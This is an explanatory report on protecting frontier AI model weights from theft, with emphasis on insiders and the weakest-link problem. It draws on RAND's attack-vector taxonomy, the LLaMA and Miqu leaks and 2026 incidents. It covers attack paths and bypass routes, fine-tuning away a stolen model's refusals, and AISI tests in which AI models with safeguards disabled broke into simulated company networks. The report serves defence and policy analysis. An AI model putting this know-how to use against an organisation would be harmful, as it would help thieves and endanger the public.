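# Insider risk and the weakest-link problem in securing frontier AI model weights

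## What are model weights, and what does a thief gain from them?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns a prompt into a response, and they are stored in a file that someone with the right access can copy. Anyone who has a copy and the computers to run it can use the model's abilities without the restrictions its maker places on customers. Companies that build frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) therefore try to keep the file secret. They have to guard it against criminals, foreign intelligence services and insiders, meaning employees, contractors and suppliers' staff with authorised access to the company's systems, premises or information.

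Much of the thinking on this problem goes back to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and then proposed five security levels for weights. RAND left out models whose weights the developer has chosen to publish, because guarding one copy achieves nothing once anyone can download the model. Many developers do publish their weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to "open-weight" models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Only open-weight release gives outsiders the file containing the weights.

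### From training run to file

Training begins with an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has and how the numbers in them combine. At the start the weights have arbitrary values and the output is gibberish. The training software gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold what the network has learned from the data, in a form no person can read. Later, shorter rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and the resulting changes to the weights are saved in the same file.

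Developing a leading model is expensive. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year). It also cites a reported training cost of $78 million and a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

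The file is large, though not by data centre standards. Its size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a few consumer hard drives can hold. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as "reaching terabytes" and expected them to grow, but it based that figure on an outside estimate for GPT-4. Firm current figures are hard to give because the leading closed developers have generally not published the sizes of their models.

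The weights are also stored in more than one place. The training cluster saves snapshots during the run so that a crash does not waste all the work. Researchers load copies onto other machines to test the model, compress it or train it further. Staff use the model for their own work, often before the public can. The public service needs many servers, and each group of servers holds a working copy in memory. Some developers also deliver weights to customers who want to run the model on their own premises, where the developer depends on the customer's security.

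### What theft yields

Most obviously, a thief avoids the cost of training the model, including data collection, chips, failed experiments and salaries, and pays only to run it. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, which are the word fragments a model processes. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

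Misuse is probably a bigger worry than money. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and block certain answers, but it can't do any of this to a copy running on someone else's machines. The stolen model will still refuse some requests, as it was trained to, but the thief can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on examples the thief chooses. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND work, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that once an actor has the weights, almost nothing can prevent abuse. Bengio and colleagues reach much the same view from research on open-weight models, whose users have repeatedly undone safety training. They add that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A stolen copy would presumably be even more useful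 for this.

Developers can limit what a thief gains by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering worked ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering helps little when the dangerous ability is also the one that customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software.

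A theft is also permanent. The owner of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model, but cannot do either with a stolen copy.

A stolen model can remain useful even if a better one appears within months. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said its value depends on what the thief wants. In a contest between countries, the model loses value as its successors arrive, though he thought it could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do one terrible thing, a model capable of it stays useful even after better models are released.

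The first half of that answer has weakened since 2024, at least for China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. By that estimate, a Chinese laboratory that stole a leading American model would gain about half a year. A group that can't train models would gain far more, unless it could download something nearly as good. That option is becoming less certain. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights, and that several Chinese developers have cut back the offensive hacking skills of their new models. Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, out of general release. As developers withhold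 or weaken more of their most dangerous models, a thief gains more by stealing one.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted experts from industry, government and civil society, who also took the threat from states seriously. Out of a long list of items, the experts gave the highest score for importance to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

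### What the thief still needs

RAND names two further requirements, computing power and the architecture.

The half-cent figure describes a service already running at scale, so it understates the computing power a thief needs to get started. A file of several terabytes has to be spread over the memory of many specialised chips before the model can produce any text, and the thief must buy, rent or steal time on them. A small group with a narrow purpose can overcome this obstacle with money. Computing power matters much more to a state that wants to use the model across its economy or train a successor from it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, a gap that stolen weights would not close.

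The architecture is less of a barrier, because the shapes of the blocks of numbers in the file reveal much of it. Nevo cautioned that a thief cannot always infer all of it and also needs people who understand machine learning. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

### Easier to guard than know-how, but impossible to lock away

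A company's architecture, training methods and source code are also worth stealing, but RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many people need to know it to improve the model or make it run faster. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes frequent moves between AI companies as one way information leaks, and mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that departing staff took confidential files. No one can memorise a trillion weights, so a thief has to copy them over a network or onto a physical device, and defenders have a chance to notice or block a transfer of terabytes.

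Distillation can copy part of a model's ability without the weights, but someone who wants the whole model still has to get them. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce the full capabilities of a leading one.

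Model weights earn money only while they are in use. Customers expect a response within seconds at any hour, so the weights have to sit in the memory of machines that also take requests from the internet. Inside the company, researchers test and modify the model all day, and engineers move it between systems. RAND treats this constant availability as a limit on how far a commercial developer can isolate its models. It also points to a way of easing the problem, since most people who use the weights, such as customers or employees drafting memos, need only the model's answers and have no need to read the weights themselves.

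### The record of lost weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. More than a year earlier, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. These findings are compatible because the leakers did not have to break in.

The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta developed in 2023. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. As he understood it, one person who had the weights put them online.

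The second came in 2024. Mistral, a French company, publishes its smaller models and sells access to the larger ones. An anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a model similar to one of the paid ones, to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client. He said Mistral had distributed the model quite openly to its clients, and he responded publicly by jokingly asking for attribution.

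Both cases show how a company can lose control of its weights once outsiders hold copies. In each, the person responsible appears to have received the file legitimately, so the only known losses of leading models were the work of insiders, if "insider" includes anyone given legitimate access. The cases are weak evidence of how well a determined company can protect its weights, because neither company was trying very hard.

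Several incidents in 2026 came closer to the leading American companies, but none is publicly known to have reached the weights. In April a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group's ability to query the model was a serious failure of access control, but Anthropic could still cut them off, which it could not do if they held a copy.

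In late July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into the accounts of some OpenAI users, including company employees, through the software behind OpenAI's community forum. They were looking for flaws in the hope of a reward, and with the help of Anthropic's models it took them less than three days, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They could read conversations and could have reached connected applications such as internal email. A malicious group might have used that access to go further.

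Then in October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. The charge concerns unlawful recording, and Mint notes that his lawyer stressed to the press that it does not include theft of trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

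The lack of any confirmed theft is some comfort, but not much. When someone posts a leading model online, people notice, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. A state that copied a model and ran it in its own data centres would have good reason to keep quiet, and the original file would still be in place. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to government departments and large technology companies. He added that private companies often play down what they have lost. Attackers also have a motive to steal models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Chinese hacking groups have targeted proprietary AI research and models.

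### The steps of a theft

In the same interview, Nevo outlined how an outsider might steal the weights. The attacker runs hostile code on an employee's computer by sending him a message or luring him to a website. From there the attacker moves to the company's servers, finds the ones that store the weights, copies the file and sends it out.

Security specialists call each method in such a chain an attack vector. The whole sequence, from the first message to the stolen file, is an attack path. Its last step is exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission. An insider's attack path is shorter because it begins inside the company, sometimes on a machine that can already read the weights. The attack surface is all the points where someone could try to get in or take data out. In a large AI company, it includes every laptop, server, supplier's account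 and office door.

A security control is a single protective measure somewhere along these paths. It can be technical, such as encryption of the stored file, physical, such as a locked server room, or organisational, such as a rule that two people must approve a transfer. Many controls follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An engineer who repairs the billing system should not be able to open the weights, and a researcher who needs them for a week's experiment should lose access when the week is over.

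## Why does a large system fall at its weakest point?

Model weights are only as secure as the easiest attack path to them. A thief might reach the file through a researcher's laptop, a supplier's software or a forgotten backup, and needs only one of these paths. Securing the laptops does not make the backup any harder to steal. Along a single path, though, the thief usually has to beat several controls in turn, so the strongest control matters most, not the weakest. Someone who guesses a server's password gains little if the company encrypts the file and keeps the key elsewhere.

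A system is no safer than the easiest path an attacker can take through it, while each path is at least as safe as its best layer of protection. Defence in depth, the practice of putting several layers on the same path, makes that path harder to attack but does not block a path that bypasses all of them.

### The arithmetic of paths and layers

An attacker following one path has to get through every layer. If each layer fails with some probability p, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is the product, ∏p. Three layers that each fail one time in ten let an attacker through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%.

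An attacker with several paths needs only one to succeed, so it is easier to start with the chance that all of them fail. Let p now stand for the chance that an attack along a whole path succeeds. The attacker fails on that path with probability 1 − p and, if the paths are independent, fails on all of them with probability ∏(1 − p). The chance that at least one path succeeds is therefore 1 − ∏(1 − p).

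*Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, combines the two formulas. In one example, 100 paths lead to the target, and each path has three layers that each fail 10% of the time. An attacker has only a 0.1% chance of getting through any one path, but the chance that at least one path works is about 9.5%. The Alliance made up these numbers to show the relationship, and it doubts that anyone could measure the real ones.

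The benefit of securing most paths to the weights depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose there are ten independent paths, each with a 2% chance of success. An attacker who tries all ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the company cuts the chance on nine of the paths to 0.2% each, that attacker's chance falls to about 4%. But an attacker who knows the tenth path was neglected, and uses only that one, still has a 2% chance, the same as before.

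Repairing only the neglected path would not have helped much either. With the other nine paths each still at a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries them all succeeds about 17% of the time, and one who knows the company well picks another path. People who work there are the most likely to have that knowledge, which is one reason to consider the weakest-link problem and insider risk together.

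Real attack paths differ far more than this. The Alliance compares two ways of stealing a company's data from the cloud. A direct attack on the database has to beat three strong layers of defense and works one time in a billion. Tricking a developer into running hostile code on a personal computer, then using the login details stored in its browser, works about 0.045% of the time. Practically all of the company's risk therefore comes from the developer's computer, and making the database ten times harder to attack would lower the total chance of theft by less than one in a billion.

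A company can rank its systems and spend most on protecting the important ones, but an attacker who breaks into an unimportant one still has a path to anything valuable it connects to. For this reason the Alliance prefers to remove such paths rather than secure each one.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is only valid if the layers are independent. Two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would let an attacker through 1% of the time. But if one insider can defeat both layers in 5% of cases, perhaps an administrator who runs both the system that grants access and the system that records it, and the layers fail independently in the other 95%, the chance of getting through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

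A third layer under the same administrator barely lowers the total risk, to about 5%. If someone else controls the third layer and the administrator has no special way past it, the total risk falls to about 0.6%, even though the new layer is no stronger than the others. Strictly, a security layer is independent only if it should hold even after every other layer has failed completely. A company can't tell much about how many independent layers it has by counting products or passwords.

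Paths can also share weaknesses. One stolen password may open several of them, which makes the attacker's job easier than the formula for independent paths implies. The Alliance points out that defenders can benefit from shared points too, because a single measure there closes many paths at once. For example, defenders can filter all the data that leaves a network.

### Attackers who try again

So far each layer has faced one attempt, but Lohn (2026) considers many in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. With n independent layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. When L is small, this chance reaches L after roughly L/pⁿ attempts.

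A modest number of additional layers can offset a very large increase in attacks, as long as attackers keep no progress from earlier attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the total risk from five attempts to 0.1%. Doubling the layers to twenty would let the company face about 23,000 attempts at the same risk.

Competent attackers build on earlier attempts. Lohn also considers an attacker who learns, for whom a layer that has failed once stays broken. This attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before getting through every layer, so each extra layer adds to the expected number of attempts rather than multiplying it. For the same ten layers, the average is about 13 failed attempts, compared with about 4,600 attempts for an attacker who has to beat all ten afresh each time.

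Detection protects the defender because every attempt is another chance to notice the intruder. Lohn describes a system with 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at each attempt. Even if 100,000 separate attackers try, the chance that any of them succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in 100 million. Lohn assumes that the company repairs every broken layer after it catches someone, and that attackers don't share what they have learned.

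The result is less reassuring when the attacker is an insider. Insiders have shorter paths to the weights, and the first steps of a theft can look like normal work, so there are fewer attempts for anyone to notice.

### Why the weakest path stays weak

Companies leave some paths neglected, even though one can undo so much work, partly because many people share the job of closing them. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good, meaning that everyone involved benefits whether or not they contributed. He takes up three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had studied in 1983, and illustrates them with the defence of a city. Safety may depend on total effort, if all the builders strengthen one wall; on the weakest link, if the enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point; or on the best effort alone, if the city has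 several walls and the highest one stops the attack.

Separate paths to the weights resemble stretches of a single wall, whereas layers on one path are more like several walls, one behind another.

When security depends on the weakest link, no team has a reason to do more than the team that does least, because the extra work adds no safety. According to Varian, Hirshleifer found that such a group can settle at any shared level of effort between zero and some maximum, so low effort by everyone can be stable.

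An example with invented numbers shows how much security is lost when each team chooses its own effort. Suppose a security team, an operations team and a research team each value a secure system at 1, and the system stays secure with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the lowest effort any team makes. The security and operations teams each lose 0.1 per unit of effort. The research team loses 0.4, because every restriction slows its experiments. It stops when another unit of effort would lose it more than it gains in safety, which happens at e⁻ˣ = 0.4, when the system is 60% likely to stay secure. The other two teams then have no reason to do more. If the company instead set one level of effort for everyone to maximize total value, it would use the average loss of 0.2 per unit, and the system would be 80% likely to stay secure.

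Varian finds that when taking care is harder for some people than for others, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Making people pay for every failure, however careful they were, does not generally fix this. He proposes a standard of care, with only those who fall below it paying for a failure. This is an economic argument for minimum security rules that bind every team and supplier, including those that find the rules most burdensome.

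Everyone in that model wants the system to hold. When Varian adds an attacker, the outcome depends on how each side's costs compare with what it stands to gain. If security costs the defender little relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender must make the maximum effort and still comes under attack. A company defending weights against a state is probably in the second position. RAND notes that states with large hacking operations have already paid for their tools and staff, so one more operation costs them much less than it would a newcomer.

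Companies also leave gaps open because they don't know where the gaps are. Böhme and Moore (2010) called this situation the "iterated weakest link". In their model, a company faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. It has only a rough idea of which attacks are cheap to carry out, but the attacker knows exactly. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack that still works, if it is profitable, and the company may then buy more defences.

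Waiting to see what attackers do can be rational. A company with perfect knowledge buys 11 defences and suffers no attacks. Under moderate uncertainty, a company that must choose all its defences in advance buys 12 and earns a 31% return on its security spending. A company that can respond later starts with nine and suffers attacks in about 6% of rounds, but its return is 53%. When uncertainty is high, a company that can buy only once buys nothing.

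Something similar happened when British banks introduced PINs for payment cards. Fraud in British shops fell, and criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases where nobody checks the card. Many banks later began using card readers for online payments.

A bank can tolerate this because it loses a little to each fraud and learns from it. In Böhme and Moore's example, a successful attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. The theft of an AI model's weights is permanent, so a company cannot safely wait for the first theft to find out which path was weakest. It can learn from intrusions that it catches early and from paying testers to break in. Böhme and Moore also warn that their model leaves out the harm poor security does to the public. With a dangerous AI model, that harm could easily exceed the company's own losses.

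### The objection that most targets escape

Most people have poor security, yet most come to no serious harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that this is hard to explain if everyone is only as safe as their weakest link. They propose that criminals attack internet users in bulk and need a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

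Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains that an attacker profits only if the average gain, counting failures, exceeds the average cost, including the cost of finding victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking with some method, and one attack in 20 must pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few signs are that good, so most profitable victims escape. There are also too few criminals to attack everyone. Even two million of them would face 1,000 internet users each.

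Herley also objects that under the strict weakest-link view, where only a complete defence counts, nearly every individual measure is worth nothing and defenders have no sensible way to choose between them. The example with ten paths partly supports him, since work on nine of the paths cut the risk from 18% to 4% against an attacker who didn't know where to look.

Herley's objection is much weaker for model weights, as he more or less concedes. He accepts that a defender has to block every attack by a sufficiently motivated attacker, and he calls the traditional view appropriate where security has to be very high. His *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that attacking selected victims pays only if their value is visible and very concentrated. Frontier weights fit that description unusually well. Everyone knows which few companies have them, and a single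 file holds the result of hundreds of millions of dollars of work. A spy agency that wants the file doesn't have to sort through millions of possible victims, and it doesn't need to make a profit.

The objection is still partly right. Even a patient attacker with one target has to find the easy path, and each step of the search carries some risk of getting caught. The Cloud Security Alliance assumes that choosing where to attack takes practically no effort, which seems too strong here. Scanning a company's public servers is easy, but it is hard for an outsider to find out which researcher left a copy of the weights on which machine, something a colleague may already know.

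Defenders can also make the search slower. Herley suggests that banks create fake accounts to waste criminals' time, and decoy files could presumably do the same to someone looking for weights.

### RAND's 38 ways in

RAND identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, which gives an idea of how many kinds of path a company has to think about. The researchers searched for evidence that attackers had used each method successfully in the real world. Where they found no public evidence, they kept a method only if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

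| Category | Number of vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Talking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Finding a coding error in the software that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a backup that nobody guards |
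| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Planting hostile code in a machine-learning library |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network that has no internet connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving a small hostile device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or services that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

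RAND's main lesson is that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect against the others. For example, an excellent password system does not stop someone from stealing a hard drive.

RAND also asked its experts how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker ("operational capacity categories"), from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The scores run from 1 to 5 and are for an attack on an average technology company with ordinary security. Eight vectors seemed out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each score is for a single operation, and RAND notes that at least one success is more likely across many operations, as the formula for multiple paths implies.

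The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence, and the strongest attackers in general. They did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND notes that insiders can play a part in many of the attack categories, so the five human-intelligence vectors cover only part of the insider risk. For example, an employee can plug in a device or point out where the backups are.

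AI companies have some weak points that other software companies lack. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", because the industry moves fast and its standard tools depend on a large amount of other people's code. Usually nobody audits the firmware, the built-in software that runs the specialised chips. RAND cites a flaw from January 2024 that let one program on a shared machine read another program's data from the chip's memory, possibly including model weights.

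Disconnecting a network from the internet does not fully isolate it. Many secret government networks run automatic tests to check that they are isolated, and one of RAND's experts said that unintended connections happened about 300 times a year on such networks. People can also bring in compromised hardware. For $180, anyone can buy a USB charging cable that gives a remote attacker full control of the computer it is plugged into. Nevo was sure that staff at a technology company would use one if they found it on the cable shelf.

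### Side routes that worked

The "bypassing" category has only three vectors, but they fit the weakest-link problem most closely because the attacker never has to confront the main defences. RAND describes them as routes that are not the security team's main focus.

Extra copies of model weights, such as old training snapshots and files that researchers meant to delete, are an obvious danger because the security team may not know that they exist. Attackers stole user data from Uber through database backups, which the company kept in a separate environment that was less secure than its live service. Copies can also leak without any hacking. In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

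Configuration mistakes can open the main copy to outsiders. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers that contained passwords and keys. An access token, a digital pass, had given more access than Microsoft intended. The exposed data was 19 times the size of a two-terabyte model. In 2019 a badly configured firewall at Capital One, an American bank, let an outsider reach the account information of 80,000 customers. RAND also reports that organisations had accidentally disclosed the information themselves in more than 11% of over 20,000 data breaches made public by American government bodies.

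The remaining bypass is a second way of logging in. Companies have strengthened their main logins, typically by asking for a code or a security key as well as a password, but older logins may still be open. Attackers got into Citrix, a software company, through an old email interface. Password resets and emergency access can have similar weaknesses. RAND mentions that software teams that normally require a second person's approval commonly have an emergency route around it. An insider would know about that route and how often anyone checks who has used it.

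Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In the SolarWinds operation, they tampered with the updates that the software company sent to its customers. According to Nevo, this gave them hidden access to 18,000 organisations, of which they chose more than 200 to pursue. The targets included Microsoft, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity company FireEye. An organisation whose own defences were perfect could still have installed the update, because security teams tell everyone to keep software up to date. The attackers controlled each intrusion by hand, so this was patient work on chosen targets, unlike the bulk crime that Florêncio and Herley describe.

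Publicly known cases like these show that large organisations with capable security staff overlook side routes. We can't infer from them how often attackers prefer such routes, because nobody counts the attacks that strong main defences stopped.

### What AI does to the cost of searching

Finding a gap in a well-run network used to take skilled people days or weeks. AI models can now do some of that work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well they do it with cyber ranges, simulated company networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and solved another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

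The network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is a better test of the weakest-link problem. It has stronger controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it, so a model has to find its own. The goal was administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

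Attacking AISI's hardened cyber range was cheap for AI models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At the lower price, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 runs.

This does not prove that a model could break into an AI company's network. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop public versions from helping with such attacks. The test network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

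A router setup error also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence of their skill, but it is a fair example of the weakest-link problem. AISI built the network with a specialist security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, but the error remained.

The most important gap in the test is probably that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to alarms. AISI describes AI models that formed hypotheses, tested them and combined what they learned from different systems. That is close to Lohn's attacker who learns, against whom layers add little unless someone detects the attempts. Zero Energy had many layers and little detection, so under Lohn's model we would expect it to fall. It is still unknown how the same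 AI models would do against an alert security team.

Easier searching also weakens Herley's objection for ordinary targets. In his account, criminals leave most people alone because studying each victim takes too much effort. The Cloud Security Alliance expects AI to bring careful, individual targeting closer to the scale of bulk attacks, though it would still take resources. The change matters less for frontier weights, because states already had the money and patience to look for weak points. It matters more for smaller groups and for an insider with access but no hacking skills, who could use a model for work that used to require an expert.

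Defenders can use the same tools. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real ones. A company has some advantages over an attacker, since it can give the model its own plans and settings and let it search everywhere without having to avoid detection. But unlike an attacker, it also has to fix the gaps it finds. The Alliance expects AI to help mainly organisations that can fix gaps as fast as they find them.

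Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His advice, which he acknowledged is not new, includes taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing vulnerabilities within hours, and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.

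## Who are the insiders, and what have they done?

Haigh's advice helps keep outsiders off a network, but insiders already have authorized access. Insiders can cause harm for very different reasons, so a measure that works on some may do nothing about others.

### Kinds of insider

Some malicious insiders act on their own initiative. An engineer might copy files to start a company, to impress a new employer or to get back at a manager. No outsider has to approach them, so there may be no suspicious contact to notice.

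Others work for an outsider who recruited them. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) describes criminal groups that look for unhappy, demoted or recently laid-off workers and contact them on LinkedIn or dark-web forums. The groups offer money tied to a ransom or the sale of stolen data, and often supply tools and technical help, so a recruit needs access but not much skill.

A coerced insider helps an attacker because of a threat, perhaps to reveal an affair or to harm relatives in another country. This person may like the company and have a spotless record.

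A placed insider is already working for the attacker when the company hires them. McConnell reports that some criminal networks get their own people into companies under false identities.

Careless insiders can cause a lot of harm without meaning to. For example, a Heathrow employee dropped a USB stick full of security plans in the street.

An outsider can also use an employee's account. This person is not an insider, because nobody authorised the access, but the company's computers may be unable to distinguish them from the employee. The Hacktron researchers who broke into the accounts of OpenAI employees in July 2026 say they also reached some internal systems, including a large shared repository of the company's code, according to NDTV. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights.

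Insiders can move from one kind to another. An employee who breaks a security rule for convenience gives a blackmailer something to use, and someone who accepts a small payment for harmless information may find the next request hard to refuse. Checks before hiring can't catch an employee whose debts begin in his third year. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insiders, told Mint that companies have traditionally verified people's identities and then trusted their behavior, which can miss threats that develop later.

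### Where the boundary lies

Contractors are insiders even though another company pays them. One member of the group that gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 worked for a contractor of Anthropic. That person presumably had permission to use something at Anthropic, though not Mythos. Most insiders similarly have legitimate access to part of a company but not to the weights.

Many AI developers run their models on a cloud provider's computers. A technician who administers those servers or replaces their drives may have authorised access to machines that hold the weights. He is also an insider to the developer, even though the developer did not hire him and depends on the provider to screen and supervise him. People who have access only to the building are insiders too. Mint reports that OpenAI tells its staff to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has compromised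 the kitchen or cleaning staff.

Investors are harder to classify. Owning shares in a company doesn't give them access to its systems. An investor who attends confidential briefings has authorised access to that information, and so is an insider in a limited sense, but is still far from having access to the weights. A large investor's influence over management may be a bigger danger than anything they learn in a briefing.

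A researcher who has resigned remains an insider until the company closes his accounts and takes back his badge and laptop. After that, he still has his memory and any copies he made. The law treats memory and copies differently, though the line between them is not always clear. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against OpenAI over staff it had hired. She held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The line is clearer for weights because nobody can memorise them.

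### Five ways of using people

RAND lists five attack vectors under "human intelligence", the term spies use for getting secrets through people: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organisational leverage, and organisationally approved access.

Bribery is the most familiar way to get an insider's cooperation. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. According to Mint, prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some people will also help a cause or a friend without being paid.

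Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses threats to companies, told Mint that bad actors may look for personal secrets as well as technical ones, so they can blackmail the people concerned. An employee's private messages could be as useful to a blackmailer as his work files.

Candidate placement means getting the attacker's own person hired. The leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, which gives an attacker many vacancies to try. Placement is slow, and the candidate has to be good enough to get the job, but once hired, they have a legitimate reason to be there.

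Organisational leverage is pressure on the company rather than on an individual. An important investor, a supplier the company cannot replace or a government that controls entry to a market might demand access to the weights in return for its goodwill. The employee who then grants that access is following the company's instructions.

In cases of organisationally approved access, the company gives an outside organisation access and someone there misuses it. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks roughly fit this category, because Meta and Mistral had given the models to outsiders before anyone put them online.

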